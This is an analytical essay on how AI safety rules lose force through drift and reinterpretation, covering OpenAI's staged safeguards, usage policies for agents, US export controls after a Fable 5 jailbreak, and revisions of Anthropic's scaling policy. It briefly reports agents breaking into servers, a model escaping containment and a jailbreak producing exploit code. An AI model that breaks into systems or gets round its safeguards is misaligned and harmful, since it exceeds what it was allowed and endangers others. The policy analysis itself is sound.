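The second stage begins when employees use a model for ordinary work outside the research environment. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before this stage, it tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests replay records of earlier programming work to see how the model behaves. OpenAI also applies the same classifiers that it uses in its public products to guard against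 cyberattacks and biological weapons, and watches for attempts to send confidential data elsewhere.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs further safety evaluations, attacks the model with an automated system and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outsiders also test OpenAI's most capable models. After release, AI agents and people investigate suspicious users across accounts, which they can do only once a model has users.

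Internal use can make release safer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. A law that imposed the full duties of release on internal use might encourage companies to skip this step and discover the same failures only after release.

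So it makes more sense to have separate safeguards for each stage than one set for all of them. Training a model to refuse hacking requests is useful at release, but it would spoil a test of how well the model can hack. That test needs strong containment instead. OpenAI's three-stage system reflects this difference, but the laws above do not require other companies to copy it.

### Drift, or a gap from the start

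People had noticed that risk can begin before release by the time most of these rules were written. In 2023 the UK government warned that new capabilities and risks can appear during development as well as after deployment. OpenAI published its first framework that December, and Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, praised it for setting separate thresholds for deployment and further training. Release-only rules written after that left out a known risk from the start. Kwon and Casper's explanation, that lawmakers borrowed the assumptions of product law, also points to a flaw in the original rules rather than policy drift.

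This gap matters much more than it did, which is the evidence for drift. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* concluded in October 2026 that progress had "outpaced several practices" for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development. The institute tests frontier models for the British government, so it has seen many of them before release. The incidents of 2026 support its view, and the models of 2023 could hardly have carried out a break-in as large as the one at Hugging Face.

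Both readings can be right about the same rule. Suppose that when a legislature adopts a release-only law, 95% of the risk from AI arises after release. Three years later, internal agents have become so capable that only 60% does. The law's reach has fallen from 0.95 to 0.60. Of the 40 points it now misses, 5 were missing from the start and 35 were lost through drift. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a gap small enough for legislators to reasonably ignore can become large without any change in the text.

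The rules also differ in how well they illustrate drift. SB 53 is a poor example because its drafters included internal use, and its undefined terms were already vague when it passed. The federal bill cannot have drifted because it never became law. The EU Act is a better candidate. Its scope was uncertain from the start, but the uncertainty matters more now that internal use has grown, and the Commission could reduce it by issuing clearer guidelines.

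OpenAI's High threshold is the strongest candidate for policy drift. The company considered the risks of development from the beginning and decided that only Critical models needed safeguards during development. This was plausible when models below Critical could not work for long without a person. By July 2026 they could, and a model that OpenAI had not classified as Critical helped break into another company. OpenAI could have changed the rule at any time before then.

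It is harder to tell whether the containment had drifted too. The same barriers may have been strong enough for earlier models but too weak for those of 2026, or they may always have had serious holes that no model had looked for. OpenAI could find out by running its older models on the same tasks in a safe copy of the July environment. If the older models also got out, the barriers had never been adequate; otherwise, better models had made them obsolete.

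## Usage policies written for chatbots and applied to agents

A company's usage policy applies to the models it releases. Companies wrote the early versions of these policies for chatbots, but customers now also use agents to run programs, spend money and control machines. A clause can therefore have a different effect even if its wording stays the same.

### How a usage policy works

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The policy bans some uses outright, such as writing malware or designing weapons, and attaches conditions to others. For example, an employer that has a model rank job applicants must have a qualified person review the ranking before acting on it, and must tell the applicants that it used AI.

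The company then has to find out who is breaking the rules. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, built from Claude models, that each check for a particular kind of violation during a conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists similar tools, along with user reports and human review. In 2024, OpenAI's automated system counted each account's violations and sent warnings, but people typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead OpenAI to close an account. Anthropic can slow down or limit an account before banning it. Both companies let users appeal.

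### What changed in the wording

Google has changed its text the least. It published its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) in the chatbot era and rewrote it in December 2024, but said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite added no new policies and did not change enforcement. The rewritten *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) was still in force in August 2026, and most of its examples are about "generating or distributing content". Read literally, one example bans content that "makes automated decisions" harmful to people's rights without human supervision, but an agent that rejects a loan application makes the decision itself and may not generate any content.

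Google's usage policy has probably lost little coverage, because each set of examples follows a general ban, such as the one on compromising the security of other people's services. An agent that breaks into a server clearly violates that ban.

OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their policies more.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Wording in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: professional advice | Users may not provide tailored advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is involved (2025) | Users may not build or offer tools that give other people such advice unless a licensed professional is involved |
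| OpenAI: automation | Sensitive "decisions" need human review (2025) | Sensitive "actions" need human review, including transactions and submissions |
| Anthropic: agents | Agents that deal with the public must disclose that they are AI (2024) | Users must also ensure that everything their agents do complies with the policy |
| Anthropic: machines | No specific rule (2024) | A qualified person must be able to stop dangerous equipment at any time |

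OpenAI did not change its ban on hacking between its *Usage policies* (2025) and *Usage policies* (2026), which both prohibit using its services for the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". Over that year, its best models went from solving most of a set of hacking exercises to breaking into a hardened browser. The clause still describes the harm accurately, but each violation that OpenAI misses can now do far more damage.

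### From advice to action

OpenAI's 2025 clause on professional advice restricted what users could do with ChatGPT's answers. Some lawyers celebrated it as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT, but Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that they were mistaken and that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request.

With a chatbot, a professional can check the advice before anyone acts on it. But an agent that fills in and submits a tax return may never give any advice, so the clause on advice arguably doesn't apply. The clause on automated decisions might not apply either, because the user could claim to have made the decision to file and left only the paperwork to the agent.

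OpenAI first dealt with this through guidance. Its *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), published that July, told users not to automate "actions like stock trading". The new policy covers actions in its main text. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this as a clarification, but the change closes a loophole for anyone who read the old wording literally. OpenAI also narrowed the advice clause, which now restricts businesses that offer advice tools but not people who want help with their own affairs.

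Anthropic still exempts agents that carry out "a decision a person has already made". A manager who has decided to dismiss an employee can therefore have an agent close the employee's accounts and stop their pay without further review. This is reasonable if the agent carries out the decision correctly, but an agent that mistakes another employee with the same name for the one being dismissed does as much harm as a bad recommendation would.

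Anthropic's rules for physical equipment rely less on the agent behaving correctly. If the connection to Anthropic's services fails, the equipment must stop or stay in a safe state. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits on speed, force or drug dose, whatever the model outputs. These limits work even if the model does something nobody intended, so they should stay effective as models become more capable. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent requirement for agents that act only through software.

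### Who is responsible for an agent's actions

OpenAI's policy forbids people from using its services "for" certain purposes. If a shop owner asks an agent to collect competitors' prices, and the agent breaks into a competitor's server to get them, it isn't clear that the owner used the agent "for" a break-in.

Under the May 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, agentic uses "must still comply with the Usage Policy", but this did not settle who was at fault when an agent failed to comply. Since November, users have been responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply, including when the agents act through browsers and connected systems.

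There are good reasons to hold users responsible: they choose the task, decide which accounts the agent can reach, and have a reason to be careful because they risk losing access. However, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes users responsible for "all Actions" while warning that these may not "operate as you intended" and telling users not to rely on an action without checking it independently.

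A user can realistically check every answer from a chatbot that gives 20 in an afternoon. If an agent takes 2,000 actions overnight and each takes ten seconds to check, the user needs more than five and a half hours to check them all, and the agent has already acted. Most users will presumably check a few actions or none, so the duty to check becomes less effective as agents work for longer, even though users have formally accepted it.

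The developer is better placed than the user to fix a model that tends to break into servers, because it can retrain the model and see failures across many customers. But Anthropic's consumer terms limit what it owes a user to $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows. The policy therefore gives most of the responsibility to the person with the least control over the model's behavior. Anthropic still has other reasons to fix such a model, including its reputation and the law.

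Usage policies are harder to enforce when agents deal with each other. For example, a shopper's agent running on Claude and a shop's agent running on an OpenAI model could arrange a refund that neither the shopper nor the shop would have approved. Each developer would see only its own model's side of the exchange. Anthropic could hold the shopper responsible, and OpenAI could hold the shop responsible, but neither the shopper nor the shop gave an instruction that broke a rule.

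### Resellers and downloadable weights

Many people use a model without an account at the company that made it, such as through a cloud provider or an app whose maker pays for access. Anthropic's policy covers these people too, and its terms for sales through the reseller Carahsoft require both the customer and the customer's users to follow the policy. Google Cloud (2025) makes its customers promise not to allow misuse by their own users.

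Such promises formally extend a policy's reach, but the developer may see a reseller's thousands of users as a single account. If one of them asks for malware, the developer can ban the account, which cuts off everyone, or rely on the reseller to find the person responsible. Someone the developer has already banned can also return through a reseller that does not check.

Platforms must now get OpenAI's approval before giving other people direct access to its models. Apps that only use a model to power their own features don't need approval. The rule partly revives an old practice. According to the policy's changelog, until October 2022 developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their apps, and the following month the company replaced registration with monitoring. Anthropic bans unauthorized resale, including services that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription.

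None of this enforcement works for downloadable weights. The developer can attach a license that forbids certain uses, but people who run the model on their own computers have no account to lose and can remove any classifier that comes with it. As these models improve, more of the dangerous activity can happen where no company can monitor it, and OpenAI's policy then covers a smaller share of the total risk.

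This loss does not count as policy drift, because OpenAI could not write a clause that binds people who use another developer's weights. It can only try to slow the spread of its models' abilities. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI bans using its models' outputs to train substitutes for them, and explains that such training can transfer abilities "without carrying those safeguards over". OpenAI also has a commercial reason for the ban, since it hampers competitors.

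### Whether enforcement keeps up

*Litigating Policy Drift* treats a fixed enforcement staff, such as the American wage investigators, as a form of interval freezing. To tell whether AI companies' enforcement is falling behind in the same way, one would need to know how many violations occur, how many the companies catch, and how many people review them.

Anthropic publishes part of this. The table combines its reports from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last column is successful appeals divided by total appeals.

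| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, so Anthropic's capacity to ban accounts has clearly grown, while the number of wage investigators did not. Software can check every conversation, and a company can run more of it when traffic grows. Classifiers built from Claude may also improve as Claude does.

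But the figures do not show how many violations Anthropic misses. They also cover more than dangerous uses. The two most recent reports mention bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from unsupported countries. A wave of fake accounts could explain much of the increase.

The success rate of appeals more than tripled in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or it may have become more lenient on appeal. The workload also grew. If each appeal took ten minutes and each reviewer worked 1,000 hours in six months, Anthropic would have needed about nine reviewers in late 2025 and 66 in early 2026.

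Nobody outside Anthropic can compare this with the company's actual staff, because neither these reports nor the overview of its EU report gives the number of reviewers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 126,597 referrals to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, but it does not give the total number of bans or the number of reviewers.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, comes close to requiring the missing number. Very large online platforms must publish how many people they assign to content moderation, broken down by language, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT under this law on August 31, 2026, as a very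 large search engine. The staffing requirement mentions only platforms, so it appears not to cover ChatGPT. This is a likely case of categorical freezing, because lawmakers chose these two categories before chatbots became popular.

In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes reporting harmful ChatGPT answers from the account of an invented 13-year-old in Dublin. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports. This suggests a problem with OpenAI's handling of user reports, but the test was small, used a single account, and cannot show whether the handling has become worse or was always like this.

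Without staffing figures, nobody can tell whether enforcement has drifted at any of these companies. A company could settle the question by publishing, for each half-year, the number of flagged cases, the number of reviewers and the typical time to a decision.

### The case for broad wording

Some of the oldest clauses still work for agents because they are general. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned gaining unauthorized access to computer systems, and that ban applies equally whether a person follows a chatbot's instructions or sends an agent. The section on hacking that Anthropic added in 2025 mostly spelled out what the general ban already covered.

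Detailed rules have aged worse. In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that developers could not build tools that write tweets or Instagram posts. In January 2022, it was still simplifying its guidelines for copywriting and article-writing apps. People now routinely use chatbots for both kinds of writing, and OpenAI's current policy lists neither as a prohibited use.

However, a broad ban can cover too much. Anthropic used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) acknowledged that this had blocked legitimate policy research and civic education, and replaced the ban with narrower rules against deception and voter targeting. Broad wording also leaves users unsure what the company will punish and gives the company more room to reinterpret the rule, as in Anthropic's disputes with governments over military use.

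A company cannot enforce a ban on "causing harm" until it has decided what its classifiers should look for. Anthropic's classifiers each detect a specific type of violation, so the company has a detailed list of violations even where its public policy is general. If that list goes out of date, the policy becomes less protective in a way outsiders cannot see.

A company can keep a general ban and regularly update a public list of examples. Anthropic does this for agents in *Using agents according to our Usage Policy*, where it applies its bans to tasks such as tracking people online and promises to add examples as agents become more capable. An outdated example does little damage because the general ban still applies. Outsiders can also check when the company last updated the list.

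## Conversion: the same rule turned to a new purpose

Broad wording helps a rule keep up with new technology, but it also makes conversion easier because the people who apply the rule can reinterpret it to serve a purpose its drafters never intended.

The political scientist Kathleen Thelen developed the idea of conversion in *How Institutions Evolve* (2004), a history of vocational training. In 1897 the German government passed a law giving associations of master craftsmen control over apprenticeships, partly to build up small business owners as a counterweight to the labor movement. A century later, unions were helping to run the training system that grew out of that law.

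Hacker and colleagues, including Thelen, emphasize that conversion, unlike drift, requires someone to redirect the rule. That person might be a judge, an official who sends a letter, or a manager who gives staff new instructions, so a conversion usually has an author and a date. Showing that the purpose changed is hard, because anyone who stretches a rule has a good reason to insist that they are only applying it.

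Conversion is most likely when a rule's wording is loose, the people applying it have discretion, and a new rule would be hard to pass. The first two conditions put a rule on the "easy to bend" side of Hacker's figure. The third matters because someone who can easily get a new law has little reason to risk a lawsuit by stretching an old one.

### Export controls on two AI models

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the order, threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreigners access without a license, as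 News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick did not explain the danger. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

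Lutnick relied on two existing powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it privately notify a company that the company needs a license, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

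Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes several ways the letter to Anthropic went further than earlier practice.

| | Earlier practice | The June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| What the government controls | Goods, software and technology; a January 2025 rule added model weights | The model itself |
| What counts as an export | A transfer of technology or source code; official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 excluded remote use of cloud software | Letting someone use the model over the internet |
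| Whom the military intelligence rule covers | Users linked to the intelligence services of listed countries | Every foreign national in the world |

The weakest legal point is probably the meaning of "export". Under the regulations, a company can export technology without sending anything abroad if it "releases" the technology to a foreigner in the United States. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

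The department could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can, with much effort, work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

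All three conditions for conversion were present. The regulations define "technology" loosely, officials can send these letters at their own discretion, and a new law would have taken much longer. Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department did not yet have that power. The government had also given up a better tool, the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, calling it a burden on innovation.

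The department can argue that none of this was conversion, because officials applied export controls to a new product for their existing purpose of keeping dangerous technology away from foreign militaries. A foreign intelligence service would want a model that can write working cyberattacks, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives this concern a factual basis.

The way the dispute ended suggests otherwise. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for future models. These are terms a safety regulator would set, and none of the published ones keeps foreigners from using Fable. The classifier applies equally to Americans.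 Unless the undisclosed terms are very different, officials used export law mainly to make a model safer for general release.

The benefit to public safety is less clear. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results as the jailbroken Fable, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, the shutdown prevented few attacks. For two weeks, it also cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws. The lasting gain is the classifier. The Commerce Department's testing center examined Anthropic's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Spencer Fane. However, the classifier sends blocked requests to an older model, which Anthropic admits will frustrate users.

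### A voluntary framework that works like licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing.

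Trump could hardly have ordered more than a voluntary system. Mandatory licensing would have needed an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and courts would quickly have blocked it without one, as Just Security argued. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

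After June 12, declining looked much riskier. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

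In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, technology policy expert Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The administration now determines what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Conner regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later developer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because officials had acted after release and without agreed thresholds for what makes a model too dangerous.

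The government says the framework remains voluntary and that the June 12 letter was a separate decision about a particular risk. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the model and needed no review by other departments. But Kessler also gave the best support for Conner's argument. S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked how the government could make the next company come forward, he answered that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

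Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, yet it still lost the product overnight. This gives other companies a reason to wait for explicit approval, even when they are cooperating. Conner goes too far in suggesting that the administration punished companies for not complying with its requests, because Anthropic's case does not show what happens to a company that refuses.

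The system also lacks much of what people expect from licensing, where applicants can normally read the standards and appeal a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that officials had declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. So a developer may need approval in practice without knowing the requirements.

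Officials converted export law here, while the framework kept its original purpose of letting the government test models early. The threat of export controls made it much harder for companies to stay out of the framework. That could increase its protective force considerably, because testing can't protect anyone from the most dangerous model if its developer doesn't take part.

Protection gained this way is easy to lose. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls but named no criteria, and a later secretary could stop sending letters. A court could end the practice. On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Officials could also use the same discretion for purposes unrelated to safety. Conner imagines an administration that secretly lets one political party's committee use a new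 model before an election, but not the other's.

### One clause in OpenAI's framework, two readings

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring any such model to have safeguards against its own misbehavior, such as deceiving users or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the requirement to cover only models that were High in cybersecurity and also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

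If OpenAI had always meant this, it correctly applied a poorly drafted rule. If it adopted the narrower reading because it wanted to release the model, it weakened the rule without changing the wording. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened. With a statute, they could consult committee reports or see how officials had treated earlier cases. But OpenAI both wrote and interprets this clause, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity, so there was no earlier case to compare.

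Even on the less flattering account, this would be an unusual kind of conversion. Under both readings, the purpose of the clause is to prevent harm from a model that acts against its developer's wishes, but the readings differ on how many models it covers. As in conversion, someone with discretion uses loose wording to get a different result, but nobody has put the clause to a new use. It is more accurate to call this a disputed interpretation that may have reduced the rule's reach.

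The narrower reading should matter less as models improve. A model that can work for days without help clearly has long-range autonomy, so both readings would require the safeguards. Until then, OpenAI's judgment about how much autonomy is enough determines whether the clause applies. A company that wants outsiders to trust such judgments could publish its interpretation of an ambiguous clause before it has a model whose safeguards depend on that interpretation.

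### Military customers and permitted uses

The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which prevents contractors from using Anthropic's AI in their work for the military, as Thomas and colleagues explain.

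In the disagreement about permitted uses, the department asked Anthropic to give up two restrictions, and Anthropic declined. Giving them up would have been an open revision, not conversion. A serious argument for the department's side is that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and a private supplier that adds its own limits makes decisions that voters cannot reverse. Anthropic's side also has force, because the law on surveillance and weapons is older than these models and may permit things that only became practical with them. If it does, a ban on the two uses protects people against drift in the law.

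The designation is a better example of conversion. Congress wrote the supply-chain risk rules to keep adversaries from sabotaging or spying on military systems through the equipment the military buys. Anthropic had openly refused two uses of its product, which is very different from secretly tampering with it. If the department argued that any supplier able to restrict its product is a risk to military operations, that reasoning would cover almost every software company with terms of service. The administration has defended the designation in federal court, according to the Center for American Progress.

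The same administration therefore stretched two laws against the same company within about four months, with opposite effects on safety rules. The export letter led Anthropic to add a safeguard, while the supply-chain designation pressured it to drop two restrictions. The designation could also influence other companies. OpenAI signed its own contract for AI services on classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic, and Conner thinks OpenAI took note of what had happened.

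A contract that permits "all lawful uses" is easy to convert. Suppose a company signs one with the military because the government's lawyers consider it illegal to use AI to build profiles of citizens from commercially available data. Two years later, new lawyers conclude that this is legal. The military may now use the model to build such profiles, although neither the contract nor any statute has changed. A clause that specifically banned these profiles would still forbid them. Such a clause can become outdated, like the detailed usage policies that once banned tweet-writing tools, but it gives the customer much less room for reinterpretation.

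### Safety institutes with a new mission

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious crime and national security, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy appears to have shifted from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

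The new names and missions look like revision, since both governments announced them openly. Neither institute had its own founding statute, so ministers could change its purpose without asking the legislature. But revision changes a rule's text, and many of the rules and agreements an institute depends on may keep their old text. Before the change, the American institute's parent agency had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. If the center kept using those agreements, with the same text, for its new security work, that was conversion, even though officials had revised the mission.

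The June 2026 dispute gives a clearer example of conversion at the American center. When a member of Congress asked whether the export agency had done its own analysis of Fable, Kessler pointed to the center. The center also tested Anthropic's new safeguards before the decision to lift the controls. It had begun as a partner for companies that volunteered their models. Without needing a new name, it was now supplying evidence for decisions about whether a company could sell its product.

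Whether the public lost protection depends on the risk. The British institute's new mission does nothing for a person rejected by a biased hiring system, but it may give more protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks if staff who used to study bias now test models for hacking ability. A single verdict on the renaming would hide this difference, so, as with drift, it makes more sense to measure the change separately for each harm.

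### When a law makes a voluntary framework binding

OpenAI's framework was a voluntary promise when the company first published it in 2023. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company can now be fined for breaking a commitment it originally wrote to reassure the public, even if the wording has not changed.

This is layering, because the legislature had to pass a new rule to give the framework its new function, although it resembles conversion if one looks only at the framework, whose text is the same. It would have been conversion if California's attorney general had instead used an existing law against deceptive business practices to sue a company for breaking its safety promises. The company would have faced similar pressure to keep them, but a judge would first have had to accept that the old law applied to AI safety.

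The layered rule is more secure because it does not depend on a creative reading of an older law. It also turns disagreements about a framework's wording into legal disputes. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex had violated SB 53, so OpenAI's explanation of what it had meant by its framework's wording became a legal defense. Companies now have a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because those are harder to violate.

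The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* says that one choice California faces as it puts the law into effect is how detailed the frameworks should be. A detailed framework would leave less room for the argument OpenAI made about GPT-5.3-Codex, but the state would find it harder to apply to an unforeseen danger.

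## Open rewriting, and whether drift is the right diagnosis

A company that dislikes a clause in its safety framework can rewrite the clause instead of reinterpreting it. If frameworks lose protections mostly through such rewrites, policy drift is the wrong diagnosis for them, even if it fits laws with fixed thresholds well.

### The argument for drift

The claim that AI rules lose force through drift rests on four premises:

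1. How much a rule protects people depends on how well it fits its circumstances.
2. The circumstances of AI change fast.
3. Rules change more slowly.
4. People who gain from an outdated rule can often delay the update.
5. Therefore, rules lose protective force without anyone noticing.

The first premise is true of most rules, but to very different degrees. A compute threshold covers a smaller share of capable models whenever training methods improve, while Anthropic's requirement that dangerous equipment have its own limits on speed and force works equally well whichever model is in control. A framework that requires stronger safeguards for more capable models will require more each year without any change to its text, provided the company admits how capable its models are.

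The second premise has the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used non-public data to estimate how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But even at the bottom of the range, a rule now goes out of date faster than the people who wrote it would have expected from experience.

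How quickly rules change depends on who writes them. The states' threshold of 10^26 operations is the same one President Biden's executive order used in 2023. Anthropic, however, has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than three years, five of which took effect between February and July 2026. That pace is hard to call slow, but frequent revisions can still leave the outdated part unchanged.

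The fourth premise fits legislatures best, as with the ERISA exemption, because a company has no need to block changes to its own framework. But a company can delay deciding that one of its models has reached a threshold. This has much the same effect as an outdated rule, since the text stays in force but the promised safeguards do not start.

The four premises, even if true, do not show that drift goes unnoticed, because none of them is about what people notice. France and Germany noticed that the EU's compute threshold was out of date. The argument also does not establish how much protection is lost through drift compared with other causes. If a company deleted one promise, that could remove far more protection than letting ten others become outdated.

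The main rival explanation to drift is that companies' protections disappear mostly through public revisions, each with a version number and an effective date. Anthropic's policy is the best test case because no other company has had such a framework for longer.

### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. It tied levels of capability to sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined until Anthropic knew more about the models that would need them.

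In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, found that this version had only a narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

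Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the commitment to pause but widened this exception into the clause on less careful competitors. It also loosened the rules for testing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists these changes:

- Anthropic no longer had to use tests specified in advance, but had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.
- The maximum time between full assessments rose from three months to six.
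- A fixed sixfold safety margin between current models and the thresholds became a general duty to estimate how further scaling would affect the results.
- The basic security standard no longer covered distillation attacks.

Anthropic also reported where it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

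In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below. In May, version 2.2 changed a single footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

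Anthropic's stated reason was that the standard was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from getting dangerous help with weapons, and that they would be more likely to get it through a jailbreak than through a stolen model. This is plausible, but Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month, so it narrowed the standard just as it began to matter. The changelog doesn't show whether the company had corrected a mistake or found the original standard too hard to meet.

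### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, rewrote the whole policy.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No such commitment |
| Security against theft by states (RAND's fourth level) | Required at a future safety level | Recommended for the whole industry |
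| Current ASL-3 protections | Required | Anthropic will keep them whatever its competitors do |
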